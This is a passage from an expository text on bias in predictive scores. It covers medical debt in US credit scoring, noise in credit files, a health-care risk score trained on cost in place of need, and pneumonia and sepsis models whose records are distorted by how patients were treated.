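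Courts have not settled when a screening company is liable. Six days before Kelley's ruling, a federal judge in Connecticut decided a case against the same company under its former name, CoreLogic. After a full trial, Bryant (2023), in *Memorandum of Decision and Order*, found for the company on the Fair Housing Act claims but awarded one plaintiff $4,000 in damages under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Kelley explained that the plaintiffs in that case had failed to prove that the company itself made housing unavailable, and that the case concerned a different screening product. The case was on appeal in May 2024, when the parties filed the appendix posted by the National Housing Law Project (2024). A district court's decision does not bind other courts, so a court elsewhere may take either view. Even if it follows *Louis*, the plaintiff would still have to prove at trial what Kelley only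 assumed.

State law gives voucher holders more direct protection in some places. Massachusetts forbids discrimination against people because they receive housing assistance, and under Kelley's reading a company that helps a landlord discriminate can also be liable. Elsewhere, protection depends on whether the state or city has a source-of-income law. A Manhattan Institute paper on the costs and benefits of these laws notes that the federal voucher programme began as voluntary for landlords. Where no such law applies, landlords can usually refuse vouchers outright, so a better score would do little for voucher holders. Landlords covered by such a law can still reject applicants because of their scores, which makes the accuracy of those scores for voucher holders much more important.

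SafeRent's obligations remain in force, but they bind no other screening company. They had to begin by the end of March 2025 and last five years, and the clause that imposes them is not limited to Massachusetts.

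## Medical debts in credit scores

A voucher changes how financial strain leads to missed rent. With medical debts, strain leads to default in the usual way, but the entry gets into the credit file differently. An error in how a credit score treats these entries is easier to correct than one in a tenant score, because credit bureaus already have both the entries and the later loan records of the people they belong to.

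Such entries used to be very common. Brevoort (2013) reported in *Medical Debt in Credit Scoring Models* that one US credit record in five contained a medical debt, and that these debts made up 45% of entries from third-party debt collectors. Most scoring models grouped them with unpaid rent and phone bills as "collections". One insured patient complained to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, that hospitals had twice failed to bill the insurer properly and that collectors had then reported debts the patient had never heard about.

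### The 2014 study

Brevoort and Kambara (2014), in *Data point*, tested for the CFPB whether medical collections should carry the same weight as other collections. They used a nationally representative sample of about 5 million anonymised credit records, with each person's commercial credit score in September 2011, and checked who fell at least 90 days behind on an account by September 2013. They ran the test on new and existing accounts together, and again on only the accounts opened in the first three months of that period. The second test is cleaner because an existing account can affect both the score and the outcome, but only about 16% of the sample had opened an account in those three months.

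Most people with medical collections also had other kinds, so Brevoort and Kambara compared people whose collections were mostly medical with people whose collections were mostly non-medical. Among people with a score of 620, 12.8% of the mostly medical group fell behind on a new account, the usual rate for a score of 625. In the mostly non-medical group, 16.2% did, the usual rate for a score of 610. They repeated this at every score, then split people with medical collections into those who had paid most of them and those who hadn't.

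| Group, by type of collection | Median underrating, any account | Median underrating, new accounts |
|---|---|---|
| More medical than other | 8 points | 10 points |
| More other than medical | under 1 point | none (mostly overrated) |
| More paid than unpaid medical | 16 points | 22 points |
| More unpaid than paid medical | 1 point | none (mostly overrated) |

These errors are modest. Brevoort and Kambara quote an estimate that a single collection could take about 115 points off a score of 780. They examined only one two-year period and one scoring model.

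The last two rows show that people who had paid most of their medical collections were the most underrated, while people who hadn't were rated about right or too generously. Underrating may therefore depend more on whether a debt was paid than on whether it was medical, since someone who has cleared a bill has shown that they could. This remains uncertain because the study did not look separately at paid non-medical debts. The mostly unpaid group also included people with many non-medical collections, which may have hidden some underrating.

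### Recording the kind of debt

Let B stand for receiving a medical bill that could end up in collection, Z for having any collection on file, U for financial strain and Y for default. A bill or strain can lead to a collection, but only strain leads to default, so the diagram is B → Z ← U → Y. Suppose two populations differ only in how often people receive such bills, perhaps because hospitals in one make more billing mistakes. The selection node S then points at B. Using Z in the score opens the path S → B → Z ← U → Y, as in the debt-mark example.

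Recording the kind of debt blocks this path for people with a medical entry. A medical collection requires a medical bill, so the label "medical" also fixes B, which lies on the path before the collider. A small association remains along the path for people with no medical entry, because the file doesn't show whether they never had a bill or had one and paid it.

Suppose again that half of people under strain default, compared with 10% of others, and ignore people with both kinds of debt. If 80% of people with a non-medical entry are under strain, 42% of them default. If 40% of people with a medical entry are under strain, 26% of them default. In a source population where three entries in four are non-medical, a score that pools the two kinds gives everyone with an entry a 38% risk. In a target population where three in four are medical, the true average is 30%. A score that records whether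 the debt is medical gives risks of 42% and 26%, which remain correct in the target.

This works only if the step from bill to entry is the same in both populations. If hospitals in the target population send disputed bills to collectors sooner, the share of people under strain among those with medical entries might fall from 40% to 20%. Only 18% of people with medical entries would then default, so the score of 26% would be too high. In this case the selection node points at the entry, and the label "medical" doesn't block its influence. A label that separated disputed bills from unaffordable ones would help, but credit files have no such field.

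Medical bills must also be unrelated to strain, which is doubtful because illness costs people wages as well as producing bills. Fixing B then opens another path, S → B ← illness → U → Y. *The Effects of Deleting Medical Debt from Consumer Credit Reports* (Duarte, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that hospital stays account for about 4% of personal bankruptcies among non-elderly adults. That share is small, but it means some medical entries do go with a real loss of income. Finally, the source data must contain enough people with each kind of debt, correctly labelled. The CFPB's records did not allow researchers to identify medical collections before September 2011.

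### What the scoring companies and credit bureaus changed

FICO and VantageScore are the dominant brands of credit score in US lending. Between 2014 and 2017, both introduced versions, FICO 9 and VantageScore 4.0, that give medical collections less weight than other collections. VantageScore 3.0 already ignored all paid collections. But lenders can keep using old versions, and according to Duarte and colleagues, the most widely used one, FICO 8, still does not distinguish medical collections from others.

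In July 2022 the three national credit bureaus removed paid medical debts from credit files, which had been associated with the largest underrating in 2014, and began to wait a year instead of six months before listing unpaid ones. By April 2023 they had also removed medical debts under $500. CFPB's *Consumer Credit and the Removal of Medical Collections from Credit Reports* estimates that this step removed at least one entry from the files of 22.8 million people. VantageScore stopped counting all medical debts in January 2023, while FICO scores still count those of $500 or more. Between 2019 and 2024 the share of consumers with a medical collection on file fell from 16% to 4%.

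The longer wait before medical debts are reported probably changed what the remaining entries mean. Patients and insurers have more time to settle a disputed bill, so a medical debt that still reaches a credit file is more likely to come from someone who can't pay. A weight for medical debt fitted to entries from before 2022 may now be too low.

Deleting medical debts is a cruder fix than labelling them. In the invented example, a person with a medical entry has a 26% risk of default, but after deletion is scored like someone who never had an entry. The score then underestimates the person's risk, unless the rest of the file reflects the financial strain.

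### The federal rule and the case for keeping the debts

In January 2025 the CFPB issued a rule that would have kept all medical debts out of the credit reports that lenders see, and barred lenders from considering them. A regional association of credit unions and the Consumer Data Industry Association, which represents the credit bureaus, sued at once. They argued in their *Complaint* (2025) that the Fair Credit Reporting Act expressly allows bureaus to report medical debts in a coded form that protects patients' privacy, and allows lenders to use them. Under the Trump administration, the CFPB asked the court to strike down its own rule. Judge Sean Jordan did so on 11 July 2025. His *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) was based on the agency's powers under the Act, not on how well medical debts predict default.

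The dispute has since moved to the states. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), whose lawyers represented parties defending the rule, counted 15 states and the District of Columbia with restrictions on reporting medical debt by September 2026. For now, whether a lender sees a large medical debt therefore depends partly on where the borrower lives. The CFPB said in October 2025 that federal law overrides such restrictions, but acknowledged that its view does not bind the courts. A federal appeals court had upheld an earlier Maine law in 2022, but in August 2026 a federal court in Texas held that federal law overrides a Texas ban on reporting surprise medical bills. Challenges to the laws in Maine and Colorado were still pending in September 2026.

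Debt collectors and some medical providers also warned that, if the debts weren't reported, doctors and hospitals might demand payment before treatment or steer more patients towards credit cards (Medical Xpress, 2023). A California dermatologist sued the three bureaus, claiming that patients have less reason to pay when a debt won't appear on their reports. This may well be true, but it is an argument for using credit reports to collect medical bills, and it would hold even if the debts didn't help lenders predict who will repay a loan.

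A lender could argue that someone who owes a hospital $5,000 has less money left for loan payments. The diagram would then need an arrow from the debt to default. Kluender and colleagues tested something close to this by having people's medical debts forgiven in two large randomised experiments. According to Duarte and colleagues' summary, forgiveness modestly improved credit scores and card limits when the debts had been visible to credit bureaus, and otherwise had no effect. This suggests that the debts themselves do little to cause default, perhaps because people rarely pay debts like these, which sell for pennies on the dollar.

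Medical debts do predict default when considered alone, which is the lenders' best argument for using them. But Duarte and colleagues found that the association shrank by 60 to 80% once they accounted for the rest of the credit file. They also trained a flexible model on about 2.4 million people's records from 2019 to predict who would default in the next two years. Leaving out every medical-debt variable barely changed its accuracy. Late payments and heavy card balances are also effects of financial strain, so a full file already contains most of the information a medical debt could add. The test years included the pandemic, when many lenders let borrowers postpone payments, so repeating the test on more ordinary years would be useful.

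Evidence from after the bureaus deleted the small debts supports the same conclusion. Duarte and colleagues compared people whose largest medical debt was just under $500 in 2022 with people whose largest was just over. Deletion cut the number of medical collections on file by 61%, but they found no effect on borrowing, new accounts or late payments over two years. A year after deletion, they could rule out a rise of more than 5% in total balances. Their estimate for new accounts was less precise and was compatible with a rise of up to 17.6%.

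### Noise and changed meaning

A score can disadvantage a group even when every risk it assigns is correct. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants each contain 250 people who will default. In the first group, the score assigns half the applicants a 5% risk and the other half 45%. In the second, where credit files contain less information, it assigns half 20% and the other half 30%. All four figures are accurate. A lender that accepts risks up to 15% approves 500 people from the first group and nobody from the second, although 750 people in the second would repay.

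The second group's records are noisier, meaning that they predict default less well. If the score instead gave people a 38% risk when 26% of them default, the record's meaning would have changed. Lenders who have outcomes for the group can correct a changed meaning by refitting the model with the right label or by fitting a separate model for the group. Refitting can't reduce the noise, because the file doesn't contain the information needed to predict default better.

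Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, tried to separate the two among US mortgage applicants. They linked 50 million people's credit records from 2009 to 2017 with data on income, names and addresses, and used the names and addresses to infer race and ethnicity. Lenders never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid a mortgage, so Blattner and Nelson checked whether applicants fell 90 days behind on other loans, such as car loans and credit cards, within two years.

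They measured accuracy by how often a score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. On this measure, VantageScore 3.0 was 7% less accurate for minority applicants than for others, and 9% less accurate for the poorest quarter than for everyone else. Then they built their own models from up to 219 credit-file variables. If the same file meant different things in different groups, training a separate model for each group should have narrowed the gap. Both this and giving the groups equal weight in training made virtually no difference.

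Differences in credit files explained more of the accuracy gap. For people with one or two accounts, the score ranked a defaulter as riskier than a non-defaulter 72% of the time, compared with 85% for people with 10 to 14 accounts. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts. Short files, past defaults and a lack of varied loans together accounted for 46 to 53% of the gap. The rest was concentrated among people with no past default. Blattner and Nelson suggest that less stable incomes may make a first default harder to predict, but their evidence for this is weaker.

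In one model of mortgage lending, the random error in credit scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others, and making scores equally precise for both groups would close up to half of the gap in approval rates. These figures depend on assumptions about how risk and error are distributed, so they are less certain than the measured gap in accuracy.

Blattner and Nelson's result is evidence against a difference in meaning between racial and income groups, but it doesn't overturn the 2014 finding. Each of their groups includes people with medical debts and people with other debts. Entries for medical debts could therefore mean something different from entries for other debts within every group, and fitting a separate model to each group might not reveal the difference.

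Noise could still explain part of what Brevoort and Kambara saw. Blattner and Nelson's simulations show that noise alone can make people with the same score default at different rates in two groups, if the groups differ in underlying risk. When a score is noisier, default rates usually vary less with the score, so low scorers do better than their scores suggest and high scorers do worse. In 2014, people with mostly medical debts did better than their scores suggested at every score level they reached. That looks more like a change in what the score means, although few people with collections have high scores, so there is little evidence at the upper end.

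Both problems can also arise in turn from a single entry in the file. A medical debt is a weak signal of financial strain. When a model pools it with stronger signals, it gets too much weight and the score overstates risk. Labelling the debt as medical can fix this, but the debt remains a weak signal. Duarte and colleagues found that for low-income people with short files, small medical debts moved predictions up or down without making them more accurate, much as a column of random numbers did. Removing the debts removes that noise but doesn't help lenders recognise the good borrowers in this group. For that, lenders need information from outside the credit file. When Blattner and Nelson removed such information from their model, leaving lenders with only the score, the gap between groups in mistaken rejections grew.

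## A health score that predicted cost in place of need

The credit scores above did predict the outcome lenders care about. A hospital choosing patients for extra care wants to find those with the greatest health needs, but its records don't measure need, so developers train the score on a stand-in, usually the cost of each patient's care. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls the gap between a recorded outcome and the one people care about a "proxy-construct mismatch". If the relationship between the two differs systematically between groups, the result is label bias.

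In the best-known case, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, 2019).

### The score and the patients

Large US health systems and insurers used the commercial score to select patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The score predicted a patient's total medical spending in one year from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, and did not use race.

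At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015. Outside researchers rarely get to see how a commercial score works, but this team had the score's inputs, predictions and label, as well as the patients' later health records.

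At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores. To see how this affected selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

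That second figure shows how large the gap in health was, but no score used in practice could be expected to reach it. The simulation used conditions recorded in the year being predicted, and a score used in practice has to estimate those conditions in advance.

### Why the score was right about cost and wrong about need

Need and access to care both produce cost, so the diagram is need → cost ← access. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than White patients. The difference was still $1,144 when Obermeyer and colleagues held the specific illnesses constant. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Insurance had not made access equal. The researchers point to the difficulty poorer patients have in arranging care around transport,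 work and child care, and to mistrust and discrimination in the clinic.

The selection node therefore points to access, and cost is a collider on the path S → access → cost ← need. The collider here is the label, not a feature as in the debt-mark example. Among people with the same costs, those with less access are likely to be sicker, because it took more illness to produce the same bill.

Suppose each chronic condition costs $2,000 a year in a group with full access to care and $1,500 in a group with reduced access. The groups are the same size and equally ill, and the records list every condition.

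| | Full access | Reduced access |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cost of a patient with 6 conditions | $12,000 | $9,000 |
| Predicted cost, using conditions only | $10,500 | $10,500 |
| Predicted cost, using conditions and past costs | $12,000 | $9,000 |
| Conditions needed to reach a $12,000 threshold, using conditions only | 7 | 7 |
| Conditions needed to reach a $12,000 threshold, using conditions and past costs | 6 | 8 |

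The model that uses past costs predicts every bill correctly, but a patient with reduced access to care must have two more conditions than other patients to qualify for the programme. When past costs are left out, equally sick patients get the same score, although every predicted bill is wrong.

An audit against the recorded label would approve the wrong model. Write h for need, c for cost, r for the score and g for the group. Then

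P(h|r, g) = Σ_c P(h|c, r, g) P(c|r, g).

Checking whether the score is calibrated for cost in each group tests only the last factor. In the hospital's data, that factor was nearly the same for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, they cost $35,541 and $34,059 respectively. The bias was in the first factor, the link from cost back to need, which cannot be checked with billing data. Comparing overall average costs would not have revealed the bias either, because Black patients cost more than white patients ($8,442 against $7,540), but they also had more chronic conditions (an average of 1.9 against 1.2).

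### When more information makes the score worse

*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) reports the pattern in the table, using synthetic patient records that Obermeyer's team had released. The first model predicted cost without using race. At the same score, white patients had higher costs, an apparent flaw. Adding race to the model evened out the costs at the 55th percentile but widened the gap in chronic conditions.

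A theorem in Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, explains when this happens. Let Y be the true outcome, X the features already in the model and Z a candidate feature. Train one model on X and another on X and Z, both to predict the recorded label as well as possible, and call their predictions Ŷ_X and Ŷ_XZ. Then

E[(Ŷ_XZ − Y)²] − E[(Ŷ_X − Y)²] ≥ −2 E[Cov(Ŷ_XZ, Y | X)].

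The left side is the extra error from adding Z, measured against the true outcome. If the fuller model's predictions tend to fall as true need rises among people with the same X, the right side is positive and adding Z must increase the error. When the fuller model is linear in a single added feature, adding that feature increases the error if it is associated with the label and the true outcome in opposite directions, or with the label alone. Past costs in the invented example are associated with the label alone, because among people with the same conditions they predict the next bill but have no relation to need.

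Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried this on the same synthetic records. A model with 128 predictors, without past costs or demographics, found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year than a model with all 150 did. It also selected more Black patients at every programme size. Models with every feature did best in Nastl and Hardt's benchmark, but Nastl and Hardt treated the recorded outcome as the truth, so the two findings are compatible.

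It is hard to know which features to drop, because the label can't show how a feature relates to need. Isley, Gaebler and Goel, in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, suggest having experts list the criteria that matter and limiting the model to those. They tested this on 1,112 applications to a master's programme, after adding an artificial advantage for men to the scores used as labels. Models given general-purpose numerical summaries of the application texts reproduced the bias, because gender could be recovered almost perfectly from the summaries. Models limited to the experts' criteria chose stronger classes with smaller gender disparities. For a health score, doctors would have to judge whether a feature reflects illness or only the use of services.

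### What would identify need

Claims and costs alone cannot identify need, because a very sick patient with poor access and a moderately sick one with good access can have the same bills. An analyst could get further with a second measure of health, m, that depends on need in the same way in every group and on nothing else that the score uses. Then

P(m|r, g) = Σ_h P(m|h) P(h|r, g),

and the first factor is the same for everyone. If the measure differs between groups with the same score, their need must differ too.

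To find out how much need differs between the groups, the analyst needs the measure's error rates. Suppose a test detects 80% of people in need and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. If 45% of one group and 31% of the other test positive at the same score, the shares in need are 50% and 30%. A noisier test would show a smaller difference, or none in a small sample, so similar results are weaker evidence of equal need than different results are of unequal need. Mhasawade and colleagues leave open whether anyone can detect a biased label without at least one unbiased measure to compare it with.

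Knowing how access affects cost would also work. In the invented example, an analyst who knew the cost per condition in each group could divide each patient's bill by that figure to get the number of conditions. Learning those rates requires either a measure of need or an experiment that changes access without changing need. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors and found that those with Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care. Randomisation made the two groups equally healthy on average, so the doctor must have caused the difference. But the doctor's race is only one of many things that can affect access, and a correction for cost would need to cover them all.

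### Training on other labels

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way but on different labels, without using race. They then looked at the patients each model scored above its 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
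| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, but the selected patients accounted for about a quarter less of total spending. That matters if the programme exists to save money, which the researchers accept is part of its purpose. But they argue that such programmes mostly prevent emergencies and increase spending on things like primary care, so even a hospital trying to save money should prefer avoidable cost to total cost as the label.

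Doctors corrected little of the score's bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked the same number of patients at random from each score level, and 26.9% if it had picked those predicted to have the most health conditions at each level.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

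All of these labels are proxies for the benefit a patient would get from the programme. A very ill patient can gain little from an extra nurse. Neither costs nor diagnoses can show how much a patient would gain, because that depends on what would happen to the same patient with and without the programme.

### Diagnoses also depend on access

A chronic condition gets into the record only if someone diagnoses it. If Black patients' illnesses go undiagnosed more often, the gap between 4.8 and 3.8 conditions understates the difference in health, and a score trained on diagnoses has part of the same problem as one trained on cost. Suppose the test in the earlier example detects only 60% of those in need in the first group. Then 35% of that group test positive instead of 45%, and an analyst who still assumes 80% detection estimates that 36% are in need, when the true figure is 50%. The other group's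 figure is 30%, so the estimated gap is about 6 percentage points instead of 20.

Laboratory results depend less on a doctor's judgement, but hospitals have them only for patients a clinician chose to test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes how this can distort a model. Clinicians order tests using information the model lacks, so a record with no sign of disease can be associated with high risk among tested patients but not among untested patients.

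Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, avoided this problem by using UK Biobank, a research study that tested every participant's blood at enrolment. Among 186,449 people, 19% of those with blood sugar in the diabetic range, 32% of those with reduced kidney function and 62% of those with anaemia had no diagnosis or treatment on record. The researchers trained models to choose which people without a diagnosis to test. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23 to 29% fewer cases than models trained on the blood results.

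For diabetes, the whole difference came from non-white participants. The model trained on diagnoses found 32% of their unrecorded cases, and the one trained on blood results found 89%. But the blood-result model selected 74% of the non-white participants without a diagnosis to do so, and only about 3% of those selected had diabetic-range results.

Anaemia showed the opposite pattern. Among participants with low haemoglobin, 57% of non-white people already had a record of anaemia, compared with 36% of white people, and records were also more common in deprived areas. It would therefore be a mistake to correct every label on the assumption that disadvantaged groups are underdiagnosed. Blood tests can also be biased. Jeong and colleagues cite evidence that HbA1c, the usual marker for diabetes, is higher in Black and South Asian people at the same blood sugar. This may explain part of the diabetes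 gap in the 2019 study, but not the blood pressure gap.

Evaluating a model against later diagnoses can still be misleading. Jeong and colleagues trained anaemia models on different labels, and the one that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at identifying people who had low haemoglobin at enrolment.

Few health systems test everyone, so in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for unequal testing with routine records. They note that patient features and diagnoses alone are not enough to do this, so they add every confirmatory test, including negative ones, and how advanced the disease was at diagnosis. A group that doctors test less often will have fewer early diagnoses and a larger share of late ones. The method uses this pattern to estimate how many people would have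 been diagnosed if doctors had tested everyone as often as the best-monitored group.

In simulations, the under-tested group had 34% more cases than an uncorrected model predicted, and 2% more than the corrected model predicted. The researchers then applied the method to kidney disease in UK records, where people with diabetes had about ten times the odds of getting a urine test. For people without diabetes, the correction reduced the excess from 55% to 1%. The simulations are the stronger evidence, because nobody can observe how many diagnoses more testing would have produced. The method assumes that the disease worsens at the same rate in both groups and that doctors are equally likely to test either group once the disease is advanced.

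A label's meaning can differ between places as well as between groups. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that uses visits to shelters and other services as its label for homelessness. Most homeless people there use a shelter at some point, particularly in winter. In a warmer city, more homeless people may never use one, and the same label would miss them.

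### What has changed since 2019

The 2019 paper did not name the product or its developer, as Scientific American noted. Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, responded publicly and thanked the researchers for their "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost", Healthcare Finance News reported. The model did predict cost accurately, which is why the score was biased as a measure of health.

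New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth demanding that it either show that its product Impact Pro was not racially discriminatory or stop using it, FOX 5 NY reported. Whether a company can meet such a demand depends on which outcome its score is tested against, and Impact Pro had already passed when tested against cost. Obermeyer and colleagues said they were working with the manufacturer, unpaid, on better health labels for a future version. It remains unclear whether hospitals ever received that version.

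After the study, another vendor, the actuarial firm Milliman, tested its MARA scores for racial bias with similar metrics. MARA already left out past costs and made little use of procedure codes, so that extra treatment caused by poor care would not raise a patient's score. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' results support that choice of features, but limiting those features can't fully correct a score that is still trained to predict spending.

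Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, also uses a score fitted to spending, in this case to set payments to private health plans. If a group has received too little care in the past, accurate predictions of spending will keep payments for its members low. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) proposes fitting the score to fair spending targets for racial and ethnic groups, and describes two algorithms its authors built to do so. Someone then has to decide how much Medicare ought to spend on each group, because that amount can't be determined from past bills.

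## Pneumonia and sepsis scores that depend on how patients were treated

The health-cost score failed because of its label. A score trained on deaths avoids that problem, but good treatment can still make high-risk patients look safe in the records.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s a large US project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Home treatment is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues fitted eight models to the records of 9,847 hospital patients and tested them on 4,352 more.

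*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. Researchers usually compare such models by the area under the curve (AUC), the ranking measure that Blattner and Nelson used for credit scores. Guessing gets an AUC of 0.5. On one of the project's datasets, a neural network reached 0.86, while logistic regression, which gives each feature a single weight, reached 0.77.

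Another method was less accurate but produced if-then rules that people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern in the data was real, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

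The team assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have removed asthma from the inputs and retrained the network, but they couldn't see what else it had learned. For example, it might have given pregnant women a low risk for the same reason. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but in one weight that they could find and change.

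Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to a dataset of 14,199 patients, 10.9% of whom died. They fitted generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature, so people can inspect the curves one by one. A version that also included some pairs of features had the highest AUC, 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. In this model, asthma again lowered the predicted risk of death. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects that the 1990s team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care.

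They propose deleting the asthma curve or redrawing it by hand. Deleting it gives people with asthma the same predicted risk as otherwise similar patients, which is still too low if asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. To redraw it, someone has to know how high the risk should be, and they can't learn that from these records. The records cover hospital patients, so none of the curves shows what happens to people who stay at home. An ordinary accuracy test can't reveal the problem either, because patients in the test set received the same kind of care.

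### Risk under customary care and risk without treatment

Write z for a patient's features, t for treatment and y for death. A score fitted to hospital records estimates what van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, call the risk under current care:

P(y|z) = Σ_t P(y|t, z) P(t|z).

The risk observed in hospital records depends on the hospital's treatment policy. A doctor deciding whether to treat someone with features z needs to know the risk if nobody with those features got the treatment, P(y|do(t=0), z), and the risk if everybody did. The pneumonia project used observed risk in place of the risk without treatment, assuming that patients who rarely died in hospital would rarely die at home. Observed risk is still useful for other purposes. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) calls the unrepaired pneumonia model a good one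 for health insurers, who expect customary care to continue.

In this invented example, the records show whether a patient has asthma but not how severe the pneumonia is. Half of the patients with asthma have severe pneumonia. On an ordinary ward, 24% of severe cases and 6% of mild ones die. Intensive care cuts both risks by two-thirds, to 8% and 2%.

| Per 1,000 patients with asthma | Source hospital | Target hospital |
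|---|---|---|
| Severe, intensive care | 500 (40 die) | 300 (24 die) |
| Severe, ordinary ward | 0 | 200 (48 die) |
| Mild, intensive care | 400 (8 die) | 0 |
| Mild, ordinary ward | 100 (6 die) | 500 (30 die) |
| Death rate under customary care | 5.4% | 10.2% |
| Death rate if nobody got intensive care | 15% | 15% |

The hospitals differ only in whom they send to intensive care, so the selection node S points at treatment. The source's score of 5.4% doesn't carry over to the target, because holding asthma fixed leaves the path S → treatment → death open. Weighting the source's death rates for each treatment (5.3% in intensive care and 6% on the ward) by the target's treatment rates doesn't correct the score. It gives 5.8%, when the true figure is 10.2%, because treatment is a collider on the path S → treatment ← severity → death, and conditioning on treatment opens that path.

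If the records included severity, the same correction could work, and the target hospital would only need to supply records of who gets which treatment. Without severity, it must also supply records of deaths. In the example, however, the source hospital never kept a severe case on the ward, so the 24% can't be estimated from its data even if severity is recorded. The data lack overlap, which here requires every relevant combination of features to occur among both treated and untreated patients.

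The risk without intensive care does carry over to the target hospital. Setting the treatment for everybody removes the arrow from S, so the risk is 15% in both hospitals and we don't need any records from the target. This holds only if patients with asthma are equally ill in both hospitals. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) gives the general condition that anything else affecting the untreated outcome must either be in the model or have the same distribution in both populations among people with the same features.

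The 15% is hard to estimate because doing so requires a randomised trial, or records of everything that influenced both treatment and death, with enough similar patients who did and didn't receive treatment. Many developers instead enter treatment as a feature or fit the model only to untreated patients. In the example, both methods give a risk of 6% without intensive care, because only mild cases stayed on the ward.

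Van Geloven and colleagues found the same problem in a heart-disease model fitted to more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medicine, the model predicts an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. If her record is changed to say she takes no medicine, the prediction falls to 8%. This is probably because people on the medicine had a history of high blood pressure that the model left out, so the lower figure is not evidence that stopping it would reduce her risk. They also cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes of ECMO, a treatment in which a machine does the work of the heart or lungs. All 58 included only patients who had received ECMO, although 11 aimed mainly to help doctors decide who should receive it.

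Treatment can also start after the prediction. UK doctors use the QRISK3 score when deciding whether to prescribe statins. It estimates ten-year cardiovascular risk from people who sometimes began taking statins during those ten years, so some of them look safer than they would have been without the drug. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Treatment Drop-in*, describe a practical way to adjust the score using the drug's effect from clinical trials.

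### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs, and early antibiotics and fluids save lives. Epic Systems, which says its record software covers more than half of US patients, released a sepsis score in 2018 that hundreds of hospitals adopted. The first version was a logistic regression that scored each patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reports that Epic built it from over 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

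A researcher told MedCity News (2021) that Epic used billing codes as the label for sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model's inputs included antibiotics. Doctors' suspicion of sepsis therefore affected both the model's inputs and the outcome it had to predict.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested the score on 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. At the hospital's alert threshold, the score flagged 18% of all hospital stays but missed 67% of the stays that involved sepsis. About one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but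 that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently.

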